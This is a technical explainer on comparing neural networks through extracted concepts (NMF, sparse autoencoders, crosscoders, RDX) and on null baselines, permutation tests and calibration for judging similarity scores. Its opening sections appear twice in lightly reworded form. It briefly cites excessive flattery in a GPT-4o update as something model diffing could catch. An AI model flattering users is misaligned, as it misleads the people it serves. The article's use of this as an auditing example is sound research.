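# Sanity checks and baselines for concept-based comparison of neural networks

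## How concepts are used to compare two models, and which claims need checking

Concept-based comparison is a group of interpretability methods that identify what two neural networks share and how they differ. The methods break each network's internal activity into recognisable parts, called concepts, then list which concepts occur in both networks and which occur in only one. A concept might be striped fur or a blue background in an image classifier, or legal vocabulary or flattery of the user in a language model.

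Most earlier work on comparing networks produced a single number. For example, centred kernel alignment, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, takes the responses of two networks to the same inputs and returns one similarity score. *Representational Difference Distillation* (2026) points out that such a score does not show where the two networks disagree.

That gap matters to anyone who has to approve a new version of a model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare the task to version control in software, where a programmer reviews only the changed lines. Researchers call this work model diffing, and Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018. An ordinary test only catches behaviour someone thought to test for, whereas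 a list of changed concepts might include one nobody expected. As a hypothetical example, Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update of GPT-4o before the public saw it.

### Activations and concepts

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, the activation. Suppose that a layer produces d numbers per input and that a researcher runs n inputs through the network. Stacking the activations gives a table A with n rows and d columns. Single columns rarely have a clear meaning, because networks tend to spread one concept over many columns and to use one column for several concepts. Concept extraction therefore approximates the table by a product of two others:

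A ≈ UW

Each of the k rows in the table W is a concept, represented by d numbers, and together the rows form the dictionary. The table U has n rows, one per input, and k columns, one per concept. Each entry in U, called a coefficient, measures how strongly a concept is present in an input. Each activation is then a weighted sum of concepts, plus some error. To find out what a concept stands for, a researcher looks at the inputs with the highest coefficients for it. If the top nine images all show wheels, the researcher names the concept "wheel".

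Many different pairs of U and W approximate the same A about equally well, so every extraction method adds a constraint to select one. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in U or W, so concepts cannot cancel each other out, which tends to yield parts of objects. NMF also needs non-negative activations. When some activations are negative, semi-NMF can be used instead, because it requires only U to be non-negative. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) uses NMF for convolutional networks and semi-NMF for vision transformers, with k = 10 concepts for each object class.

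Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take a much larger dictionary, usually with k greater than d, and allow only a few non-zero coefficients per input. The reasoning behind them is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, a condition known as superposition, and that a large dictionary with few active entries can pull the overlapping directions apart. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, use a common version. For a single activation a, it computes

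u = TopK(E(a − b)), â = uW

Here E and b are learned weights, and TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts E, b and W until the rebuilt activation â is close to a. Each of the k entries is a latent, and researchers treat each latent as a candidate concept.

### Extracting concepts separately and matching them

The most direct way to compare two networks is to extract concepts from each and then match them. Comparing the dictionaries directly is of little use, because a direction in one network's activation space has no fixed counterpart in the other's, and the two spaces may have different numbers of dimensions. But both networks can process the same inputs, so their concepts can be matched by comparing their activations on those inputs. In *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) extracted NMF concepts from three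 object detectors and made a mask for each concept showing where in an image it is active. Their match score is the area covered by both masks divided by the area covered by at least one. They concluded that networks learn similar concepts regardless of architecture.

RSVC, the method of Kondapaneni and colleagues, illustrates a full pipeline. For one object class, it collects the images that each network assigns to that class, cuts them into patches of 64 by 64 pixels, and extracts ten concepts per network from the patch activations. It then combines the two sets of images and recomputes the coefficient tables U₁ and U₂ over all the patches, so that matching rows in the two tables refer to the same patch. Each concept is a column of coefficients, and two concepts are considered similar if their columns are positively correlated.

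RSVC has two match scores. The one that takes less compute correlates every column of U₁ with every column of U₂, which gives a 10 by 10 table, and keeps the highest value for each concept. Averaging these best matches over concepts and classes gives a similarity score for a pair of layers.

Kondapaneni and colleagues regard this correlation as a noisy lower bound, because it depends on how the extraction happened to cut up each network. If one extraction puts the ears and the snout of a dog into one concept and the other extraction keeps them apart, the best match drops, although both networks encode both features. Their more expensive score avoids one of the two dictionaries. It predicts the concept coefficients of network 2 from the raw activations of network 1, by finding the weights M that minimise

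(1/n) · ‖A₁M − U₂‖² + λ · ‖M‖₁

This is a lasso regression. The penalty λ pushes most of the weights to zero, so each prediction uses only a few columns of A₁. The match score of a concept is the correlation between its predicted and actual coefficients on images held out from training. A second regression predicts U₁ from A₂, and the two directions can give different results. In the authors' experiments, the regression usually gave higher scores than the best-match correlation, as would be expected if splitting and merging had lowered the best-match scores. They also predicted each network's concepts from its own activations. Those scores were well above the cross-network scores but not perfect, which they attributed to information lost in the decomposition.

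Across four pairs of vision models, most concepts scored above 0.6. A few scored low even though one of the networks relied on them heavily. One such concept, from a ResNet-50, belonged to the class "barbell", and its top images showed hands lifting a bar. The regression from a small vision transformer over-predicted this concept on images of weight plates and under-predicted it on images with people. The authors took this as a sign that the transformer has no concept for hands lifting weights.

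### Learning one dictionary for both networks

Separate extractions bring separate accidents, and a natural remedy is to learn a single dictionary for both networks at once. The crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues is the best-known method of this kind. It is an SAE with two inputs and two outputs. In the form that *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives for a pair of models, activations a₁ and a₂ for the same input go through

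z = TopK(½(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂)), â₁ = D₁z, â₂ = D₂z

There is one list of latents, z, and each latent has two output vectors: d₁, which helps to rebuild the activation of model 1, and d₂, which does the same for model 2. The lengths of these vectors serve to sort the latents. The relative decoder norm is

R = ‖d₁‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

A value near 0.5 marks a shared concept, a value near 1 a concept exclusive to model 1, and a value near 0 one exclusive to model 2. This could work because the original loss function penalizes each active latent in proportion to the combined length of its two vectors. If a latent is useful to only one model, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the vector for the other.

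Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative norm, with between four and five thousand exclusive to each model. They could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such latents tend to fire often and mix several meanings. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that many latents the norm marks as exclusive correspond to shared concepts.

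Universal SAEs, from Thasarathan and colleagues, instead couple the models through reconstruction. At each training step, one model is picked at random and its own encoder turns its activations into a sparse code. The decoders for all the models are then trained to reconstruct their respective models' activations from that code.

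## How concepts are used to compare two models, and which claims need checking

Concept-based comparison is a group of interpretability methods for finding what two neural networks share and where they differ. The methods break each network's internal activity into recognisable parts, called concepts, and then list which concepts occur in both networks and which occur in only one. A concept might be striped fur or a blue background in an image classifier, or legal vocabulary or flattery of the user in a language model.

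Much of the earlier work on comparing networks produced a single number. For example, centred kernel alignment, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, computes a similarity score from two networks' responses to the same inputs. *Representational Difference Distillation* (2026) points out that such a score does not show where the two networks disagree.

That gap matters to anyone who has to approve a new version of a model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares the task to version control in software, where a programmer reviews only the changed lines. Researchers call this comparison of models model diffing, and *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018. An ordinary test only catches behaviour that someone thought to test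 for, whereas a list of changed concepts might include one that nobody expected. As a hypothetical example, Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update of GPT-4o before the public saw it.

### Activations and concepts

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, the activation. Suppose that a layer produces d numbers per input and that a researcher runs n inputs through the network. Stacking the activations gives a table A with n rows and d columns. Single columns rarely have a clear meaning, because networks tend to spread one concept over many columns and to use one column for several concepts. Concept extraction therefore approximates the table by a product of two others:

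A ≈ UW

The table W has k rows of d numbers each. Each row is a concept, and together the rows form the dictionary. The table U has n rows and k columns. Its entry for input i and concept j is called a coefficient, and it measures how strongly that concept is present in that input. Each activation is then a weighted sum of concepts plus some error. To find out what a concept stands for, a researcher looks at the inputs with the highest coefficients for it. If the top nine images all show wheels, the researcher names the concept "wheel".

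Many different pairs of U and W approximate the same A about equally well, so every extraction method adds a constraint that narrows the choice. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in U or W, so concepts can only add up and never cancel, which tends to yield parts of objects. NMF also requires non-negative activations. When some activations are negative, semi-NMF can be used instead, because it restricts only U. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) used NMF for convolutional networks and semi-NMF for vision transformers, with k = 10 concepts for each object class.

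Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take a much larger dictionary, usually with k greater than d, and allow only a few non-zero coefficients per input. The reasoning behind them is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition, and that a large dictionary with few active entries can pull the overlapping directions apart. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, use a common version. For a single activation a, it computes

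u = TopK(E(a − b)), â = uW

Here TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets all others to zero. Training adjusts the weights E, b and W to bring the rebuilt activation â close to a. Each of the k entries is a latent, and researchers interpret each one as a candidate concept.

### Extracting concepts separately and matching them

The most direct way to compare two networks is to extract concepts from each and look for matching pairs. The concept vectors alone are of little use for this, because a direction in one network's activation space has no fixed counterpart in the other's, and the two spaces may differ in dimension. But the concepts can be compared on the same inputs. In *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) extracted NMF concepts from three object detectors and made a mask for each concept showing where in an image it is active. They scored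 each pair of concepts by dividing the area both masks cover by the area at least one covers. They concluded that networks learn similar concepts regardless of architecture.

RSVC, the method of Kondapaneni and colleagues, collects the images that each network assigns to one object class, cuts them into patches of 64 by 64 pixels, and extracts ten concepts per network from the patch activations. It then pools the patches from both sets of images and recomputes the coefficient tables U₁ and U₂ over them, so that matching rows refer to the same patch. Each concept is a column of coefficients, and two concepts count as similar if their columns are positively correlated.

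RSVC has two match scores, and the one that takes less computation is the correlation between columns. RSVC correlates every column of U₁ with every column of U₂, which gives a 10 by 10 table, and keeps the highest value for each concept. It then averages these best matches over concepts and classes to get a similarity score for a pair of layers.

Kondapaneni and colleagues regard this correlation as a noisy lower bound, because it depends on how the extraction happened to cut up each network. If one extraction puts the ears and the snout of a dog into one concept and the other keeps them apart, the best match drops, although both networks encode both features. Their more expensive score does without one of the two dictionaries. It predicts the concept coefficients of network 2 from the raw activations of network 1, by finding the weights M that minimise

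(1/n) · ‖A₁M − U₂‖² + λ · ‖M‖₁

This is a lasso regression. The penalty λ pushes many of the weights to zero, so each prediction uses few of the columns of A₁. A concept's match score is the correlation between its predicted and actual coefficients on images that were not used to train the regression. A second regression predicts U₁ from A₂, and its scores can differ from those of the first. In the authors' experiments, the regression usually gave higher scores than the best-match correlation, as one would expect if splitting and merging had lowered the best-match scores. They also predicted each network's concepts from its own activations. Those scores were well above the cross-network scores but not perfect, which they attributed to the information that the decomposition loses.

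Across four pairs of vision models, most concepts scored above 0.6. A few scored low even though one of the networks relied on them heavily. For one of these, a ResNet-50 concept from the class "barbell", the top images showed hands lifting a bar. The regression from a small vision transformer over-predicted this concept on images of weight plates and under-predicted it on images with people. The authors took this as a sign that the transformer has no concept for hands lifting weights.

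### Learning one dictionary for both networks

Separate extractions bring separate accidents, and a natural remedy is to learn a single dictionary for both networks at once. The crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues does this with an SAE that has two inputs and two outputs. In the form that *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives for a pair of models, the activations a₁ and a₂ for the same input go through

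z = TopK(½(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂)), â₁ = D₁z, â₂ = D₂z

There is one list of latents, z, and each latent has two output vectors: d₁, which helps to rebuild the activation of model 1, and d₂, which does the same for model 2. The lengths of these vectors serve to sort the latents. The relative decoder norm is

R = ‖d₁‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

A value near 0.5 indicates a shared concept, a value near 1 a concept exclusive to model 1, and a value near 0 a concept exclusive to model 2. This could work because the original crosscoder's loss function penalizes each active latent in proportion to the combined length of its two vectors. If a latent is useful to only one model, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the other model's vector.

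Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative norm, with between four and five thousand exclusive to each model. The researchers could not easily interpret most of the exclusive latents, and Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such latents tend to fire often and mix several meanings. According to *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), many latents that the norm marks as exclusive correspond to shared concepts.

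Universal SAEs, from Thasarathan and colleagues, link the models through reconstruction. Each training step picks one model at random and turns its activations into a sparse code with that model's own encoder. Every model's decoder then reconstructs that model's activations from this one code. After training, the researchers counted how often each latent fires in each model and summarized the spread across models as an entropy, which is 1 for a latent that fires equally often in all models and 0 for one that fires in a single model. With three vision models and 6,144 latents, over a thousand latents had an entropy of 1. A second group had entropies around 0.6, close to the 0.63 of a latent that fires equally often in two models and never in the third.

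A latent can fire equally often in all three models but on different images, so the authors also counted co-fires, the cases where a latent fires in all three models on the same input. Co-fires made up 27% of the firings in DINOv2, 34% in SigLIP and 33% in the ViT classifier. A latent can therefore look universal by its entropy while firing mostly on different inputs across the models.

Other joint methods differ in how much they require the models to share. *SPARC* (2025) forces the same latents to be active in every model, though their strengths may differ. Zhu and Luo's *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) learns one dictionary for all the models plus a private one for each.

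What counts as a "shared" concept depends partly on the method. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard et al., 2026) separates two properties that earlier work had conflated. Translation means that the code computed from one model is enough to reconstruct the other's activations. Concept consistency means that both models produce the same code for the same input. On vision models, SAEs trained for translation scored 0.73 on translation and 0.22 on consistency. SAEs trained for consistency scored 0.60 on consistency and 0.14 on translation, and that translation score was no better than with no link between the models during training. A crosscoder scored 0.79 on consistency with its combined code, but 0.00 when each encoder had to produce a code alone. Much of the agreement in a crosscoder thus comes from adding the two encoders' outputs together,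 so a shared latent is weaker evidence than it seems that either model would yield that concept by itself.

### Comparing distances between inputs

RDX, which Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, introduced, has no dictionary. It searches for groups of inputs that lie close together in one model and far apart in the other. For every input i, it ranks all other inputs by their distance from i, separately in each model. Ranks make the two models comparable even if one of them has activations a hundred times larger. Writing r₁ and r₂ for the rank of input j in the two lists, RDX computes

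G = tanh(γ · (r₁ − r₂) / min(r₁, r₂))

The division gives more weight to close neighbours. Moving from rank 500 to rank 600 and moving from rank 1 to rank 101 are both changes of 100 places, but the quotient is −0.2 for the first and −100 for the second. The tanh function limits the result to between −1 and 1, and γ sets how fast it levels off. A strongly negative G means that the pair is much closer in model 1.

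RDX converts these values into affinities, high where G is negative, and applies spectral clustering, which groups inputs with high affinity to one another. It shows a small grid of images from each cluster. The grid itself is the concept, so the user doesn't have to guess what a vector means. However, RDX splits a property that varies by degrees, such as roundness, into separate grids. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of inputs, and the RDX paper used about 5,000 inputs.

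### Four claims, and how each can be false

The outputs of these methods support four kinds of claim, which need different evidence:

- *Both models have this concept.* Mikriukov and colleagues made this claim about object detectors.
- *Only this model has it.* Thasarathan and colleagues found latents for converging perspective lines that fired in DINOv2 alone.
- *The models are this similar.* An average of match scores, such as RSVC's, is a claim of this kind.
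- *This difference explains their behaviour.* Jiralerspong and Bricken linked a latent exclusive to Qwen3-8B to the model's censorship of topics sensitive in China, and supported the link by strengthening and weakening the latent and watching the answers change.

An invented example shows how each can fail. Two networks, P and Q, classify photographs of boats. The test set contains four kinds of image patch in equal numbers, and extraction yields two concepts from P and three from Q, with these coefficients:

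| Patch shows | P: sail | P: hull and mast | Q: blue sky | Q: hull | Q: mast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a sail against blue sky | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a hull | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a mast in front of a warehouse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| open water | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P's sail concept and Q's sky concept have identical columns, so their correlation is 1.00. Their top images are also identical, and anyone who looked at them would call both concepts "sail", but Q responds only to the sky. The input data caused this false match, because every sail in the test set stands against a blue sky. If the researcher adds equal numbers of sails against grey cloud and blue skies without a sail, the correlation falls to 0.25. Lasso regression would not have helped on the original patches, because the sky in Q's activations predicts P's sail coefficients perfectly.

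P's concept "hull and mast" correlates at only 0.58 with each of the two most similar concepts in Q. With a cut-off of 0.7, the comparison would wrongly list it as exclusive to P. Q also represents hulls and masts, and the sum of its two columns reproduces P's column exactly. The false difference arises because the extraction merged hulls and masts into one concept in P but kept them separate in Q. Here lasso regression does help, since it can add Q's two columns together.

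RSVC's average of best matches is 0.75 for this pair, but a false match raises that figure and a false difference lowers it. If the extraction had drawn three concepts from P and separated the hull from the mast, the average would have been 1.00 with no change to either network. This dependence on the number of concepts also appears in practice. When Kondapaneni and colleagues increased the number of concepts per class, the number of dissimilar ones grew disproportionately.

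Suppose that P mistakes fishing boats for yachts more often than Q does. An analyst who has found one seemingly exclusive concept, "hull and mast", might blame it for the errors, although the networks do not differ in that concept. Even a real difference in concepts may not affect the output. For example, P could have a concept for the photographer's watermark that its later layers ignore. Kondapaneni and colleagues address this with a replacement test, which swaps one network's predicted coefficients into the other and measures the effect on the output. The RDX paper notes that only some of the differences found among photographs of maple trees correspond to differences in classification.

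### Why pictures and scores need a reference point

Top images can make two concepts look more alike or less alike than they are. Kondapaneni and colleagues warn that two concepts can share their top images while their coefficients on all other images are entirely uncorrelated. Their regression makes this more likely because squared error penalises mistakes on the largest coefficients most. In the RDX paper, Kondapaneni and colleagues compared an early and a late checkpoint of a small digit classifier, with accuracies of 94% and 98%, and found that NMF produced practically the same image grids for both. The checkpoints differed in the smaller coefficients, on digits that the early checkpoint classified with less confidence, and these digits don't appear among the top images.

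Whether a similarity score of 0.6 is high depends on what unrelated networks would get from the same procedure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) call a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline" because many common measures give unrelated representations a positive score. This score rises with the width of the networks and with the number of layers searched for the best match.

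Another problem is that most of these methods return an answer whatever the networks are like. A best-match correlation always has a best match. RDX produces as many clusters as the user requests, and with two nearly identical networks it would fill them with noise. To obtain exclusive concepts from an ordinary crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken took the 500 latents with the most extreme relative norms for each model, a rule that yields 500 even if no concept is exclusive. Their own variant sets aside a fixed share of the dictionary for each model before training. In all these cases, a list of matches or differences is not evidence in itself, and has to be compared with a list whose status is known.

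Three reference points make such a comparison possible. The lower one is a null baseline, the score that remains when the researcher destroys the structure in question, for instance by shuffling which input in one model goes with which in the other, and repeats the whole analysis. The upper one is a reproducibility ceiling, the score the method reaches when it compares a model with itself or with a copy that differs only in its random seed. The third is a planted difference, a known difference that researchers build into two models to check whether the method finds it. Kondapaneni and colleagues, for example, trained one network to use a pink square in bird photographs and another to ignore it.

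## How many matches chance produces

Two networks with nothing in common still yield a best match for every concept, with scores well above zero. Scores between unrelated concepts vary around zero, but a matching method computes thousands of them for each concept and keeps only the highest. If chance scores follow a bell curve, the largest of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the largest of 1,000 about 3.2, and the largest of 24,576 about 4.1. The examples below use 24,576, the size of an SAE dictionary with 32 latents for each of the 768 numbers in an activation.

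### The best of many random directions

When two dictionaries belong to the same activation space, as with a model and its pruned or fine-tuned version, researchers can match concepts by the cosine similarity of their vectors. Take one concept vector and compare it with m vectors that point in random directions in d dimensions. The share of all directions whose cosine with the first vector is at least c is roughly

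(1 − c²)^(d/2)

In many dimensions this share is tiny even for a modest c, because almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one. Out of m random vectors, about m times this share will reach the value c. The best match should lie near the point where that expected number falls to one:

m · (1 − c²)^(d/2) = 1, and therefore c = √(1 − m^(−2/d))

For m = 24,576 and d = 768, the highest cosine expected by chance is about 0.16. A dictionary ten times as large would raise it only to 0.18.

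The number of dimensions matters far more, and the width of the layer can overstate it. A layer may produce 768 numbers per input while nearly all the variation in them lies along 50 directions. Concept vectors fitted to such activations lie close to the space spanned by those directions, and with d = 50 the formula gives 0.58. The formula slightly overestimates because the expression for the share omits a factor below one. Under the exact distribution, the median best cosine is about 0.145 for 768 dimensions and 0.53 for 50.

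In the 50-dimensional case, the number of chance matches depends heavily on the cut-off for a match. With a cut-off of 0.5, about 90% of the concepts in a random dictionary would have a match in another random dictionary of the same size. At 0.6 the share drops to 4%, and at 0.7 only about three of the 24,576 concepts would have one.

Researchers often show the most similar pair from a whole comparison, which is the best of m² candidates. Replacing m with m² in the formula above gives a similarity of 0.23 for 768 dimensions and 0.74 for 50. Random matrix theory provides a check on the first figure. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the asymptotic distributions of coherence* (2014) proves that the largest correlation L among p independent random columns of length n satisfies √(n/ln p) · L → 2, provided that extreme entries are rare enough. With p = 24,576 and n = 768, L is again about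 0.23. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, found that the behaviour of this maximum depends on the ratio of ln p to n, just as the result of the formula depends on the ratio of ln m to d.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) matched SAE latents from language models before and after pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero. It counted two latents as matched if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine was at least 0.7, and repeated the count with cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.9. It used the match rate between SAEs trained with different random seeds as a baseline, but made no comparison with random directions. The dictionary for Gemma 3 1B has 9,216 latents in 1,152 dimensions, so the calculation gives a best chance cosine of about 0.13. Chance would reach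 0.7 only if the activations effectively occupied fewer than about 27 dimensions, so random alignment is an unlikely explanation for the 67% of latents that survived one of the milder prunings. The 0.5 cut-off leaves a smaller margin, since chance reaches it at about 63 dimensions.

### Concepts that fire rarely

For models with different activation spaces, the match score is usually a correlation over shared inputs. A correlation is the cosine between two columns of coefficients after subtracting their means, so the number of inputs replaces d in the formula. For 10,000 tokens of text, the formula gives only 0.045 as the highest correlation expected by chance, which would make almost any match look better than chance.

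For SAE latents this figure is far too low. Suppose each model has 24,576 latents, and each latent fires on just 5 of the 10,000 tokens, chosen at random, always with the same strength. The chance that two given latents share a token is about 5 × 5/10,000, or 0.25%. With 24,576 candidates in the other model, each latent shares one token with about 61 of them on average. Sharing one token out of five gives a correlation of about 0.2, so practically every latent has a chance match at that level. The probability that two given latents share two tokens is about 2 in a million. Multiplying this by the number of candidates gives 0.049, so about one latent in twenty has a partner with a correlation of 0.4.

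The formula fails here because it assumes that many inputs contribute a little to each correlation. In a column with five non-zero entries out of 10,000, each of those entries lies about 45 standard deviations from the mean, so a single input on which both columns happen to be non-zero determines the correlation.

Real latents do not fire on random tokens either. If they all fire only within the same 1,000 tokens, for instance because none fires on punctuation or function words, 99% have a partner that shares two tokens, and the typical best correlation by chance doubles to 0.4. No general formula covers such cases, so researchers have to measure the chance level on their own data.

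### The permutation null, step by step

A permutation null does this by breaking the link between the two models and leaving everything else in place. For concepts extracted separately from two models, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run both models on the same n inputs, compute the coefficient tables U₁ and U₂, and carry out the complete comparison. Call the final score T. It could be the average best match or the number of matches above a cut-off.
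2. Put the rows of U₂ in a random order. Row 17 of U₁ may now describe a photograph of a dog and row 17 of U₂ a photograph of a bridge.
3. Carry out the complete comparison again on U₁ and the reordered U₂, and record the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B null scores.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as T)/(B + 1).

Reordering whole rows changes the order of the values in each column but not the values themselves. A latent that fired on five tokens still fires on five, and two latents of model 2 that tended to fire together still do. The reordering removes only the correspondence between the models. The null scores therefore reflect the actual firing rates and dictionary size, whereas the formula for random directions requires assumptions about both.

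Step 3 has to include the search for the best partner. If an analyst kept the original pairs and recomputed only their correlations on reordered rows, the null scores would centre on zero, while the original score is an average of maxima. Step 3 also has to repeat any filter or choice of layer that depends on how the two models' data line up. Separate extraction does not need to be repeated, because it does not use the pairing of inputs. A crosscoder does use the pairing during training, so a complete null would require fully retraining it on mismatched activations for each reordering.

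The p-value is the probability of a score at least this high if the pairing of inputs carries no information. The 1 in the numerator counts the original order, which is one of the possible orders, so the p-value is never zero. With 10 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, so no result can be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. With 500 shuffles, the lowest is about 0.002.

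The procedure also assumes that any order of the inputs would be equally likely if the models were unrelated. Neighbouring tokens in a document violate this assumption because their activations are similar. For grouped data, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted permutations, which shuffle only within groups or move whole groups. For text, an analyst could swap whole documents of equal length.

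### Testing thousands of concepts at once

An average over all concepts needs only one significance test, but a list of shared concepts needs a test for each concept. At a significance threshold of 0.05, comparing two unrelated models with 24,576 latents would produce about 1,230 shared concepts by chance.

The stricter remedy is to record only the highest match score in the whole dictionary for each shuffle, and to accept a real match only if its score exceeds 95% of these maxima. This keeps the probability of even one false match below about 5%. However, latents that fire often have a different chance level from those that fire rarely, so the raw scores may need rescaling first.

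The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false matches among those reported. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last position j at which the p-value is at most (j/m) · q, where q is the tolerated share. Every concept up to that position counts as a match. For example, if five concepts have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.20, and q = 0.05, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so the first three concepts count as matches. The fourth does not, although its p-value of 0.045 would pass a single test at 0.05.

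Large dictionaries also need many shuffles. With 500 shuffles and 24,576 latents, at least 982 latents would have to reach the lowest possible p-value before the procedure could accept any of them. If the models shared only a handful of concepts, the procedure would report none of them, even if they matched perfectly.

### Similarity scores after calibration

A p-value shows whether a score exceeds chance, but not by how much. In February 2026, Gröger and colleagues proposed a corrected score for this purpose. They sort the observed score together with K shuffled scores and take the value at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, as a threshold τ. With α = 0.05 and K = 200, that is the 191st of 201 values. The calibrated score is

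s_cal = max((s_obs − τ)/(s_max − τ), 0)

where s_max is the highest possible score, usually 1. A raw score of 0.60 shrinks to 0.20 if τ is 0.50, but only to 0.56 if τ is 0.10. A perfect score stays at 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. They recommend at least 200 shuffles.

Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For these studies, each shuffle applies one new order to all layers of the second model, then takes the maximum over all layer pairs again. Retaking the maximum in each shuffle is essential because, in a test on pure noise, scores still rose with the number of layers when each layer pair was calibrated separately and the maximum was taken afterwards.

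Gröger and colleagues applied the method to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' 2024 proposal that as models become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even when one processes images and another text. The test used 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Calibration reduced the correlation between the language model's capability and the pair's similarity, measured by linear centred kernel alignment, from 0.86 to 0.45. For a version of the measure that already corrects for small samples, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01.

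The trend persisted on a measure that counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Its correlation with capability was 0.85 before calibration and 0.84 after. There was little to correct, because unrelated models would share only about 1% of these neighbours (10 in 1,023), whatever the width of their layers. All 204 pairs also remained significantly similar, even on the measures that lost most of their trend, so calibration weakened the evidence that models grow more alike but not the evidence that they are somewhat alike.

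The authors concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods and not on global structure. In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the neighbour measure differs from the global ones in two ways: it is local, and it ignores distances, using only which inputs are neighbours. They added a global measure that also ignores distances. It connects all the inputs in each model by the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that both trees contain.

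They ran 500 shuffles per model pair, recomputing the maximum over layers each time, and found significant overlap for all 204 pairs on both measures after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The global measure also rose with capability. When they counted a shared link only if its length agreed closely in both models, most of the similarity disappeared at both scales, with 5.8% of the local score and 5.5% of the global score remaining at a moderately strict setting. The similarity that survives calibration, at either scale, is therefore agreement about which inputs belong together. This is mildly encouraging for methods such as RDX, which compare ranks of neighbours instead of distances, although neither study tested a concept-based method.

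### Random pairing of SAE latents

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a shuffled baseline to concepts themselves. They asked whether the latents of two language models are arranged in similar ways, even if the individual latents differ. They paired latents by what they fire on, then compared the geometry of the paired vectors.

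Both models process the same text (22,500 tokens for the Gemma models), and each latent in one SAE is paired with the latent in the other whose activations correlate most with its own. Filters then remove pairs with punctuation, blanks or padding among their top tokens, pairs without a common keyword among their five top tokens, pairs correlated below 0.1, and cases where several latents have the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remain.

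The remaining output vectors go into two tables, with the two members of each pair in the same row. The tables have different axes and often different widths, so the comparison uses singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). This method first reduces each table to the directions along which its rows vary most. It then finds a weighted sum of each table's columns such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the rows. It repeats this for further sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. A score of 1 means that a linear transformation turns one reduced table into the other. The baseline is the SVCCA score after shuffling which row of one table goes with which row of the other.

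Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.70, against an average of 0.009 for random pairs. The baseline for these large models used only 10 random pairings, at one layer pair, so the p-value formula above could not give less than 0.09. The gap is still wide enough to make chance pairing an implausible explanation. A second measure, which correlates the distances between latents in the two models, gave 0.195, against 0.0004 for random pairs. As in the work on whole representations, the agreement in distances was real but much weaker.

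Lan and colleagues also tested groups of latents that fire on related words, here with 1,000 shuffles per group. These are the SVCCA results for layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B and layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Group | Score | Average of shuffled pairs | p | Latent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and roles | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 36 |
| Emotions | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 35 |
| Calendar | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 105 |
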